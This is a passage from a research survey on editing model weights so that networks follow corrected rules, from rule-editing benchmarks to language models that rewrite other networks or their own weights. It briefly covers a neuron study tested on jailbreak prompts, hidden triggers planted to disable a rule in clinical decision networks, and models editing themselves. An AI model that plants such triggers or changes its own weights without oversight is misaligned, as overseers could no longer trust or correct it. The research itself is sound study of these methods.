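Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built the newer RuleEdit from 80 geometry rules. They write each rule as a formula, a description in words and a worked numerical example, and test whether all three change together. According to Wang and colleagues, who extended the benchmark to 200 rules in April 2026, existing editing methods struggled to carry a change from one form to the others.

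The 200 rules cover mathematics and physics. Wang and colleagues specified a false version of each rule. Google's Gemini wrote the prompts and answers from a template, and one person checked them all. For the geometric mean, the three target answers are the formula √(a+b), the description "taking the square root of the sum of the numbers", and the example √(16+9) = 5.

Wang and colleagues first used causal tracing, adding noise to the rule's name, to see where models handle each form. In GPT-J, restoring layers 2 to 4 helped most for formulas and descriptions, and restoring layers 13 to 15 helped most for worked instances. The most helpful layers followed the same order in the other three models, at 3 to 5 and 12 to 14 in Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 7 to 9 and 15 to 16 in LLaMA-3-8B.

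This evidence is weaker than it looks. The tracing used only 200 distinct examples per form, each repeated five times to make 1,000. Tracing also works only if the model gives the right answer. When asked to substitute 12 and 13 into the formula for the geometric mean, the unedited GPT-J multiplied them and answered 156 without taking the square root. If it failed on many other instances, the peak in the middle layers may have more to do with arithmetic than with where the model stores a rule.

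The editing method Distributed Multi-Layer Editing (DMLE) makes two MEMIT-style updates. One changes the early layers to fit the formula and the description together, and the other changes the middle layers to fit the worked instance. The table gives the results for GPT-J in per cent. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the answers. "Prompt" means stating the edited rule in the prompt instead of changing the model.

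| Measure | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | Prompt | DMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 80.17 | 88.88 | 94.50 | 67.00 | 95.00 |
| Generalization | 44.33 | 41.83 | 1.17 | 51.16 | 58.17 |
| Locality | 17.25 | 44.75 | – | – | 46.79 |
| Instance portability | 20.50 | 23.08 | 4.33 | 30.92 | 59.19 |
| Rule understanding | 9.13 | 11.25 | 2.00 | 18.88 | 84.92 |

The edited GPT-J gives √(12+13) = 5 for the new pair of numbers, so the rule carried over to an instance outside the edit. But when prompted for the formula of the arithmetic mean, the model starts writing about the geometric mean instead. This is the kind of leak described earlier, probably caused by the two names having similar keys. The model still gets the area of a circle right. Locality was 46.79%, meaning that more than half of the checks on other knowledge failed.

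A second example is the law of refraction, which relates the angles of a light ray on either side of a surface. The edit replaces the multiplications in the real rule, $n_1\sin\theta_1 = n_2\sin\theta_2$, with subtractions. Afterwards, GPT-J correctly applied the new rule to one set of numbers but gave a garbled formula when the question used different words.

DMLE did slightly better on the two Qwen models, with a rule understanding of 85.50% on Qwen2.5-7B and 87.63% on Qwen2-7B. On LLaMA-3-8B it reached only 45.88%, and its reliability was 54.16%, compared with 95.17% for stating the rule in the prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest that DMLE inherits a weakness of MEMIT, whose reliability on this model was 53.50%. The settings or the greater difficulty of rules seem more likely causes than the model itself, because Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, got a reliability of 99.8%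 when they used MEMIT to edit single facts into the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

### How much of the gain comes from the layers

Wang and colleagues attribute DMLE's lead to its choice of layers. However, DMLE edits all three forms of a rule, while the other methods in the main table edited only one form at a time, and their scores are averages over those separate edits. It is not surprising that changing only the formula leaves the description and the worked instance as they were.

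The ablation separates the effects of these two differences. The table adds MEMIT's scores from the main comparison as a starting point. "Same layers" refers to the default range of layers for editing facts.

| Edit | Qwen2-7B: instance portability | Qwen2-7B: rule understanding | LLaMA-3-8B: instance portability | LLaMA-3-8B: rule understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, one form at a time | 39.92 | 19.63 | 26.58 | 12.38 |
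| All forms, separate updates, same layers | 50.58 | 82.50 | 35.50 | 42.25 |
| All forms, one joint update, same layers | 51.42 | 84.25 | 37.25 | 43.00 |
| All forms, separate updates, early and middle layers | 63.92 | 84.88 | 40.42 | 44.25 |
| DMLE | 64.58 | 87.63 | 41.21 | 45.88 |

On Qwen2-7B, DMLE scores 68 points higher than MEMIT on rule understanding. Editing all three forms in one fixed range of layers accounts for 62.9 of those points, or about 92%. On LLaMA-3-8B, it accounts for 89% of the gap. The remaining five points on Qwen2-7B correspond to roughly ten of the 200 rules, so part of that difference could be chance.

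The measure also favors any method that edits all three forms. In the geometric-mean example, the question that tests the description appears to match, word for word, the prompt the editor used for it. The question therefore measures something close to reliability for DMLE, but for a method that edited only the formula, it tests whether the change spread to the description.

The choice of layers matters more for instance portability. Moving the updates to the early and middle layers raised it by 13.3 points on Qwen2-7B, more than editing all three forms did (10.7), and by 4.9 points on LLaMA-3-8B. This is the study's best evidence for choosing layers by form, and instance portability is the measure that matters most to someone correcting a rule.

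Even so, the gain may come from using more layers rather than from matching them to where the model stores each form. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that writing an edit into several layers, instead of ROME's single one, raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 points, nearly doubling it.

Another possible cause, though probably not the main one, is a collision between the three forms. They share a subject, so in MEMIT they also share a key. If a layer has to return several different values for one key, the best compromise is their average, which may not work for any of them. Dong and colleagues had this problem when they edited several facts about the same subject, and merging the conflicting values largely solved it. A single joint update should also avoid the collision, but in the ablation it improved instance portability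 by less than two points over separate updates. A collision could still be the main cause if one value vector can't hold all three forms.

A more direct test would swap the two ranges, putting the instances into the early layers and the formulas into the middle ones. A sharp drop in scores would indicate that the tracing had picked out the right layers. The ablation did not include this test, and Hase and colleagues found that tracing hardly predicted where editing a fact works best.

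### Rules from textbooks

All these rules come from outside the model. Wang and colleagues took theirs from Wikipedia and a physics textbook, and Zhou and colleagues built theirs from collections of laws, medicines and historical events. The experiments therefore show whether an editing method can install a given rule, but not whether it can correct one that the model already follows.

Before the edit, GPT-J's formula for the geometric mean depended on the wording of the prompt. One prompt produced *a* × *b*, without the square root, while another produced the correct formula, the square root of the product. The unedited model apparently had no single rule for the geometric mean that could be corrected. A faithful set of extracted rules would have to describe how the answer depends on the wording, and an edit based on those rules would have to change several things.

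Wang and colleagues also excluded rules that were long or had many conditions, which extraction often produces, and kept only those that fit into a one-line formula. In the trials with text patterns, the corrections that helped most were exceptions, such as not counting numbers with a slash as quantities. Wang and colleagues did not test whether an editor can add an exception to a rule while leaving the rest of it intact.

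### Facts that follow from other facts

Rules connect facts to one another. If someone edits a model to name a different US president, its answer about who the president's spouse is should change too. Cheng, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Logical Rules in Knowledge Editing*, used logical rules to work out which related facts to update.

Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) tested whether edits spread this way by themselves in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*. They used a program to find rules in DBpedia, a database of facts from Wikipedia, and had a language model write multi-step questions. One of their rules is that spouses usually have the same nationality, so editing the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship also changes the expected answer for her husband's nationality.

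They report F1 drops of up to 24 points between questions about the edited facts and questions about their consequences. The largest drop, from 24.58% to 0.45%, came from fine-tuning GPT-2 large. ROME's F1 on GPT-2 medium fell from 16.36% to 8.67%. These models have at most 1.5 billion weights, far fewer than the ones in the RuleEdit experiments.

The benchmark is weak evidence about how edits spread, because the edits mostly failed, with an F1 of 16% on the edited facts. A third method, which changes the activity of selected neurons, scored higher on the consequences (14.26%) than on the edited facts (1.34%). Failed edits can't produce correct consequences, so the model could probably already give many of those answers before the edit. Some of the benchmark's rules are also doubtful, such as the one that a woman's change of citizenship changes her husband's.

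ChainEdit, by Dong and colleagues, works out the consequences of an edit first and then writes all of them into the weights, rather than relying on the model to infer them. In their example, an edit makes Carol the father of Alice. One rule is that a person's mother is the father's spouse, so ChainEdit asks the model who Carol's spouse is, gets "Mary", and adds a second edit that makes Mary the mother of Alice.

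The rules come from Wikidata, another public database. For each relation, Dong and colleagues sampled 10,000 pairs and looked for other paths that often connect the same pairs, which gave 3,120 candidate rules. They had a language model judge each rule in plain words and kept those it rated "true" or "usually true".

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in per cent. "Consequences" is the share of correct answers about facts that should change as a result of the edit.

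| Editing method | Consequences, without ChainEdit | Consequences, with ChainEdit | Reliability, without | Reliability, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 18.6 | 58.7 | 99.8 | 90.0 |
| MEMIT with merged values | 19.3 | 61.5 | 98.8 | 98.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 19.2 | 65.5 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| LoRA | 23.7 | 65.7 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

All four methods reach about 60%, so the gain seems to come mainly from listing the consequences rather than from how they are written into the weights. For the two versions of MEMIT, scores on facts that should not change moved by less than six points in either direction. The remaining errors are partly due to the benchmark, which assumes intermediate facts that may not match what the model has learned. When Dong and colleagues kept only questions whose intermediate facts the model had learned, the score with merged values rose to 71.0%. Without ChainEdit it stayed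 at 19.5%, so the model didn't combine the new fact with what it had already learned.

Checking the rules with a language model, instead of just taking the most frequent ones, usually made little difference. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it added 7 points for MEMIT with merged values and less than 2 points for each of the other methods.

ChainEdit keeps the rule outside the model as readable text, uses a program to apply it, and writes only the resulting facts into the weights. A corrected extracted rule could be handled the same way, by running it on many inputs and writing the new answers into the model. This suits rules about people, where an edit has only a few consequences. The altered geometric mean has a separate consequence for every pair of numbers, so no list could cover them all, and the model would have to generalise from the listed examples.

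Some rules also don't determine which facts should change after an edit. If someone edits the model so that Alice and Carol are siblings, the rule that siblings have the same father doesn't determine whether Alice's father should become Carol's or the other way round. Dong and colleagues store both possibilities and let the user choose.

Dong and colleagues warn that the number of edits may grow exponentially as the rule set expands. In their tests with a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model and merged values, the score on consequences fell from 61.0% when they inserted two edits at a time to 52.1% when they inserted a hundred.

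## Changing neurons, circuits and single weights to match a rule

Editing methods such as ROME calculate a weight change from a prompt and the desired answer, without anyone needing to know what the changed layer does. Researchers have also tried first describing in readable terms what a feature, neuron, circuit or single weight does, and then changing that part. So far this has produced precise repairs only in networks with a few thousand weights. In language models, researchers have mostly switched parts off while the model runs. The weight edits that did help language models mostly targeted a general symptom, such as endless repetition, rather than a rule.

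### Removing features that people judged irrelevant

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), researchers corrected a classifier by reading descriptions of its features and switching some off. The classifier used Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights, to tell professors from nurses from their biographies. They trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so it could get every training example right by recognising gender.

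They used sparse autoencoders to break the classifier's activations into features and found 67 that affected its answers. For each feature, they read the texts that activated it most and looked at the words whose probability changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to a person's profession, including some that promote female-associated words in women's biographies, and set those 55 to zero. They used no new labels. The table gives the results in per cent on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. If the classifier's answers carry no information about gender, they match the person's gender 50% of the time.

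| Classifier | Profession right | Answer matches gender | Profession right, worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features off, chosen by people | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Same, then retrained on the biased biographies | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features off, chosen automatically using balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons off, chosen the same way | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
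| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Here the deletion happens inside the network, so it changes the classifier's own answers, whereas deleting "amazing" from J-Miner's scorecard leaves the classifier as it was. People's choices of what to delete worked as well on average as automatic choices made with the balanced labels, and better for the worst group. Single neurons were much less useful. Essentially none of them was interpretable, so the researchers gave up on judging them.

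The set-up was favourable, though, with only two professions and one planted shortcut. It is also fairly easy to recognise that a feature for female pronouns is irrelevant to nursing, and the researchers themselves judged the features. The language model's weights stayed the same, so the autoencoders have to keep running beside it to find and remove the features.

Later tests mostly replaced the human judges. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) extended the method to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights, and had a language model decide which features were interpretable. Scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81, so the automatic shortlist probably accounted for most of the effect. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used no judge and removed the features with the largest effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set. This requires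 labels for the unwanted signal, which the original method was designed to avoid needing. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that another way of finding the circuit matches or slightly beats the 2024 results on the same task. These tests support removing features, but the evidence that people can choose the right ones still comes mainly from those 67 features.

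### Neurons tied to a rule

*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) presents MechaRule, which starts from extracted rules and looks for single neurons. For arithmetic, it collects a model's right and wrong answers to problems with numbers below 300. A language model proposes yes/no properties, such as whether the first number is divisible by 3, and a rule learner combines them into rules that predict which problems the tested model answers correctly.

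MechaRule then compares questions that match a rule with questions that don't. It replaces the activations of a group of neurons with average values and measures the share of answers that change. If that share is very probably below 20% in both sets, it drops the group. Otherwise it splits the group in half and tests each half, so it takes ten splits to get from 1,024 neurons to one. For every neuron that remains, MechaRule learns a second rule that predicts which questions get a different answer when that neuron is switched off.

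The tests covered arithmetic and jailbreaking (wording harmful requests so that a model doesn't refuse them) on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. MechaRule found 1,749 neurons. For 399 of them, the rule predicted the neuron's effect on held-out questions with a correlation of at least 0.7, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When Sovrano and colleagues shuffled the labels before extracting the starting rules, only 124 neurons reached that threshold. Splitting the questions by the model's activations instead of using starting rules gave 342, so the starting rules helped only moderately.

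| Model | Arithmetic accuracy (%) | Neurons found | Neurons with a rule that held on new questions | Wrong answers that some neuron's removal corrects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8 | 135 | 114 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2 | 40 | 12 | 48.6 |
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 2.0 | 310 | 115 | 11.7 |

The last column makes repair look easier than it is. A wrong answer counts there if switching off at least one of the neurons, on its own, makes it right. Every right answer the three models gave can also be made wrong in the same way, so an editor couldn't just switch off all the neurons. The editor would have to know which neuron to switch off for each question, and the figures come from trying each one. Sovrano and colleagues mention that a rule based only on the question could in principle make this choice in advance, but the percentages in the table don't measure that use.

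The search is also much better at finding neurons whose removal does damage than neurons whose removal helps, which are the ones that matter for repair. Sovrano and colleagues compared it with switching off every candidate neuron separately, for one starting rule per model. On arithmetic, MechaRule found 456 of the 596 neurons whose removal spoils right answers, but only 24 of the 207 whose removal corrects wrong ones. MechaRule doesn't change any weights, and the researchers leave editing to later work.

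### Circuits in models with few connections

In an ordinary model, a description of a neuron is little help in understanding the individual weights around it. Individual weights are easier to understand in OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers. Gao and colleagues (a different team from the one behind J-Miner) trained these models on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

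They wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they found the smallest set of network parts that could still do the task well with every other part frozen at its average activation. As a check, they removed only those parts, and performance on the task collapsed.

One task is to close a string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and the channels that components read from or write to) and 9 connections. It works in two steps:

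1. The first feed-forward step produces two signals at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark. It copies the second signal to the current token, where a positive value favours a double mark and a negative value a single one.

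This circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Someone editing the circuit could therefore list every connection that a change might disturb, which is not practical in a dense network.

### Predicting failures from the description

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with "]" or, if one list is inside another, with "]]". Each opening bracket turns on a detector. An attention head in the third layer then spreads its attention evenly over all tokens, so its output is an average:

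$$\text{depth signal} \propto \frac{\text{number of opening brackets}}{\text{number of tokens}}$$

Another head compares this signal with a threshold and favours "]]" if the signal is above it.

This description implies two ways the circuit should fail. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 0.15. With ten tokens, a simple list has a signal of 0.1 and a nested list has 0.2, so the model gets both right. With twenty tokens, the nested list's signal falls to 0.1, and the model should wrongly close it with a single bracket. A stray opening bracket in a comment before a simple list should raise the signal and make the model close the list with two. Gao and colleagues found both failures in the full sparse model. Lengthening the list also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so the description predicted a failure in models it was not derived from.

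The failure is easier to predict than to fix. A fix would have to stop the signal from depending on length, for example by making the head attend only to brackets and one fixed token. The signal would then grow only with the number of brackets, like the feature in GPT-2 small that tracks the word "games". But the circuit's channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, compared with 41 for the quotation-mark circuit, so rewriting the head could affect other behaviour. The published experiments find the errors but do not correct them in the weights.

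Gao and colleagues picked three circuits because they looked simple, and reading each one still took about a day. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers could not yet scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them readable.

### Bridges from a sparse model to a dense one

To get around that problem, Gao and colleagues tried using a sparse model as a readable stand-in for an existing dense one. They trained a four-layer sparse model alongside a four-layer dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two in both directions before each attention and feed-forward step. Training also required a run that starts in one model and crosses a bridge into the other to end with nearly the same predictions as the dense model.

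They could then change a named part of the sparse model and translate the change. If *a* is the activation of a sparse channel on the real input, *a′* is its activation on a contrasting input, and *g* is the bridge's direction for that channel, the dense model's activations change by

$$s\,(a' - a)\,g$$

where *s* sets the strength, from 0 (no change) to 1.

In one experiment, the researchers gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark and moved the sparse channel for the type of mark towards its value for a single one. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In the other experiment, the correct next token was a colon after "while True" and a new line after "return True". Moving the sparse channel for this distinction made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

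This is the most direct demonstration that a readable part of one model can steer another, but it is very preliminary. It covers two tasks and one small dense model, and the researchers chose the channels by hand. They changed activations during a run, not the dense model's weights, and did not report how the changes affected the model's behavior on unrelated text.

It is also unclear how closely a sparse model follows the workings of the dense one. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) used a related approach, further training an already trained GPT-2 to make its attention sparse, and concluded that such training reorganises the computation instead of just trimming it. The sparse and dense circuits overlapped by only about 40–50%. Bridges might do better, since they force the two models to agree layer by layer.

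### One weight at a time

If each weight had its own readable rule, someone editing the model could look up which weights to change. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested how often such a rule exists. They set a single weight to zero, ran the model on a body of text and noted where its predictions changed most. A language model read those places and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. For one weight, the predictions changed most around words such as "called" and "shouted".

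A good rule should cover the places where the weight matters and leave out the others. Let $L_0$ be the intact model's prediction error, $L_{off}$ the error with the weight at zero, and $L_f$ the error with the weight switched on only where the rule applies. Then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{off} - L_0}$$

The "inverse" is the same quantity with the weight switched on only where the rule does not apply. The rule's score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse. For example, the error might be 2.000 for the intact model, 2.010 without the weight, 2.002 with the weight on only where the rule applies, and 2.009 with the weight on only where it does not. The recovery is then 0.8, the inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.8. A rule that applies to no more than half of all tokens passes if it scores at least 0.75.

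The table gives the percentage of non-zero weights whose rule passes on the text used to write the rules, and the percentage whose rule passes reliably across ten new texts.

| Model | Weights that are zero | Passing on the original text | Passing reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues (code) | About 99% | 37.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | About 98% | 21.4 | 9.6 |
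| Dense model trained on the same stories | None | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M | None | 12.0 | 0.4 |

The two models trained on simple stories make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Sparsity raised the share of weights with a reliable rule about sixfold. The drop from the third column to the last shows why rules need to be tested on new text. For Pythia-70M, about 29 out of 30 rules that seemed to work failed that test.

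Even a reliable rule describes only when a weight matters, not what the weight contributes or what value it should have instead. The study did not edit any weights. The result for dense models is mostly negative. In Pythia-70M, hardly any single weight has a human-readable function that a corrected rule could change.

### Retraining only the faulty part

Another way to limit side effects is to find the part responsible for an error and train only that part. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with two models of eight billion weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They searched for rows of the feed-forward weight matrices whose removal corrects wrong answers without changing right ones. They then trained only those rows, about 1.5% of the total, on corrected answers.

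On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen's accuracy rose from 80% to 91%, compared with 88% after LoRA fine-tuning. Llama's rose from 73% to 77%, while LoRA lowered it to 50%. On eight unrelated benchmarks, Qwen's average stayed at 66.6%, and Llama's fell from 62.4% to 61.2%, compared with 56.6% after LoRA. Location also seems to matter more here than in the fact-editing tests of Hase and colleagues. When Liu and colleagues started their search from random rows, removing the rows it ended with corrected at most 13.5% of the errors on average, compared with 90–95% for the rows their method found.

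However, the repairs work less well when problems are reworded. For five recurring types of maths error in each model, removing the rows raised accuracy by an average of 87 points in Qwen and 75 in Llama. When the same problems were reworded, the gains were 15 and 46 points. In a medical test, Llama's accuracy on the questions chosen for repair rose from 0% to 81%, but its accuracy on the full benchmark stayed at 59%. Most of the chosen questions had also been training examples, so the model may largely have learned those particular answers.

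RESCUE involves no readable rule. It outputs a list of rows, and using it does not require knowing what those rows compute. Someone with a corrected rule could still use the rule to generate corrected answers for training and RESCUE to limit which weights change. Liu and colleagues did not test this combination.

### A language model repairs small networks

In late 2026, researchers began having language models do the editing, which Takehi and colleagues at MIT call weight-space programming. According to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), they had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a version of the game Breakout. The model wrote them in a single reply, without running any code. The network scored 517 points, compared with 25 for a network of the same design after ordinary training.

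*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) uses the approach to make networks follow a written rule. The networks are not language models. They decide whether a request for a radiotherapy plan can go to automatic planning or needs a physicist. Each has eight inputs, and most have 433 weights and biases. The protocol has four rules, one of which is that a physicist must see the request if the dose limit for the spinal cord is lower than the patient's anatomy allows.

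The researchers planted flaws through the training data. In some networks, one rule had applied during training only when another did, so the network never learned the first. Other networks had a shifted threshold, or a hidden trigger that switched a rule off. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, received the protocol in words and the weights as numbers. Without tools or examples, it had to find any deviation from the protocol and return the smallest correction.

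The shifted threshold shows how direct such a correction can be. A unit that detects a shortfall of *d* grays (the unit of radiation dose) in the spinal cord limit switches on when

$$\frac{w\,d}{10} + b > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when } d > -\frac{10\,b}{w}$$

With a weight *w* of 2 and a bias *b* of −0.52 (invented numbers), the unit does not respond to shortfalls below 2.6 grays. Setting the bias to 0 makes it respond to any shortfall. Claude repaired these networks by changing one to three biases. When a network had never learned a rule, Claude usually wrote a new detector into units that were almost never active.

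Claude identified the broken rule in 16 of the 18 flawed networks and removed all 16 flaws. The table compares its repairs with two alternatives on about 417,000 test requests.

| Repair | Flaws removed | Numbers changed | Right decisions that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16 of the 16 it had found | 1 to 53 (median 3) | None in 14 networks, 2 and 18 in the others |
| Script that was told the broken rule | 18 of 18 | – | None in 12 networks, up to 5,074 in the other six |
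| Retraining on 200,000 labelled requests | 18 of 18 | 432 or 433 of 433 | 0 to 114 (median 3) |

The script was told which rule was broken and wrote an exact detector for it into the least active units, but it did not check whether this spoiled other decisions. Its edits harmed a third of the networks, even though each network had only 433 numbers. Retraining did about as little damage as Claude's edits and fixed the two networks that Claude had missed, but a person can check three changed numbers much more easily than 433.

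Several results suggest that such edits need testing. In one network with a hidden trigger, Claude blamed the wrong rule, and its edit made 1,181 correct decisions wrong. It also reported a flaw in one of five healthy networks, and that edit made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. Some repairs used weights of 100,000 or more, which are too large for the 16-bit arithmetic that networks often run in. In that arithmetic, most of these networks sent every request to automatic planning, including all those that a physicist should have seen. Running the networks on test requests and comparing the answers with the protocol revealed every flaw in less than a second.

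The repairs also don't require a deep understanding of the network. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes the tested model's weight reading as "local arithmetic plus priors" and warns that a successful edit may come from search. The clinical results partly fit this description. Except for one trigger, all the flaws Claude found by reading were visible in single units, and a simple statistic chosen for each type of flaw also found them.

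### The same approach on language models

Language models are much harder to repair in this way. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) gives language models 42 tasks that involve editing networks of 2,000 to 7 billion weights. An edit's score depends on how much of the possible improvement it achieves, and a 10% drop on unrelated tests lowers the score by a fifth. The models doing the editing can analyse the weights, but they can run the edited network only within a small budget, if at all.

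GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.93 out of 1 on reading weights and 0.86 on writing small networks from scratch. It scored 0.57 on the repair tasks but skipped the four that were hardest to run, which involve endless loops in a model's reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.40 on all 13 repair tasks. When the network was a language model, no editor's repair came close to one found by training. The scores are lower bounds because Marasini and colleagues gave zero to every run that their monitoring had flagged and nobody had reviewed yet.

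In one group of tasks, the editors had to distinguish repairs that are difficult from repairs that are impossible because the model never learned the necessary knowledge. The Claude models scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, so they would be little help to someone deciding whether a small edit can make a model follow a corrected rule or whether the model needs more training.

Editors did better when they could test their changes. In *Keel* (2026), by Fan, He and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra repaired two small models that often repeat themselves until they run out of space. Several copies of the editor worked independently, and a program kept only edits that reduced the failures without lowering accuracy on 1,000 questions the editors had not seen. On six image benchmarks, the two-billion-weight model's average accuracy rose from 65.2% to 72.3%. That gain includes the effect of forcing the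 model to answer when its time is nearly up, which alone raised accuracy to 71.3%.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let models edit themselves in the same way. A 27-billion-weight Qwen model raised its accuracy on new maths problems by 6.6 points in its best session. It withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions. The nine-billion-weight version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

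The target in both studies was a symptom, and the basic tool in the self-editing sessions shows why this is easier than a rule. It replaces a weight matrix *W* with

$$W - \alpha\,u u^\top W$$

which weakens everything the matrix writes in the direction *u* by the fraction α. This suits a fault like repetition, where one direction does harm on many inputs. But the change applies to every input, while a corrected rule usually calls for a new answer on some inputs and the old answer on the rest.

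Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, report edits that do depend on the input. A model can normally learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. They measured how such examples shift the model's activations and wrote that shift into its weights. The sparsest edits changed units that had been almost always inactive so that they responded to the format of the prompt. Without examples in its prompt, the edited model did the task about as accurately as a model fine-tuned on those examples, and its general language ability usually did not suffer. But accuracy fell when the wording changed, because the edit had tied the new behaviour to the form of the question, much as ROME ties a new fact to the name of its subject.
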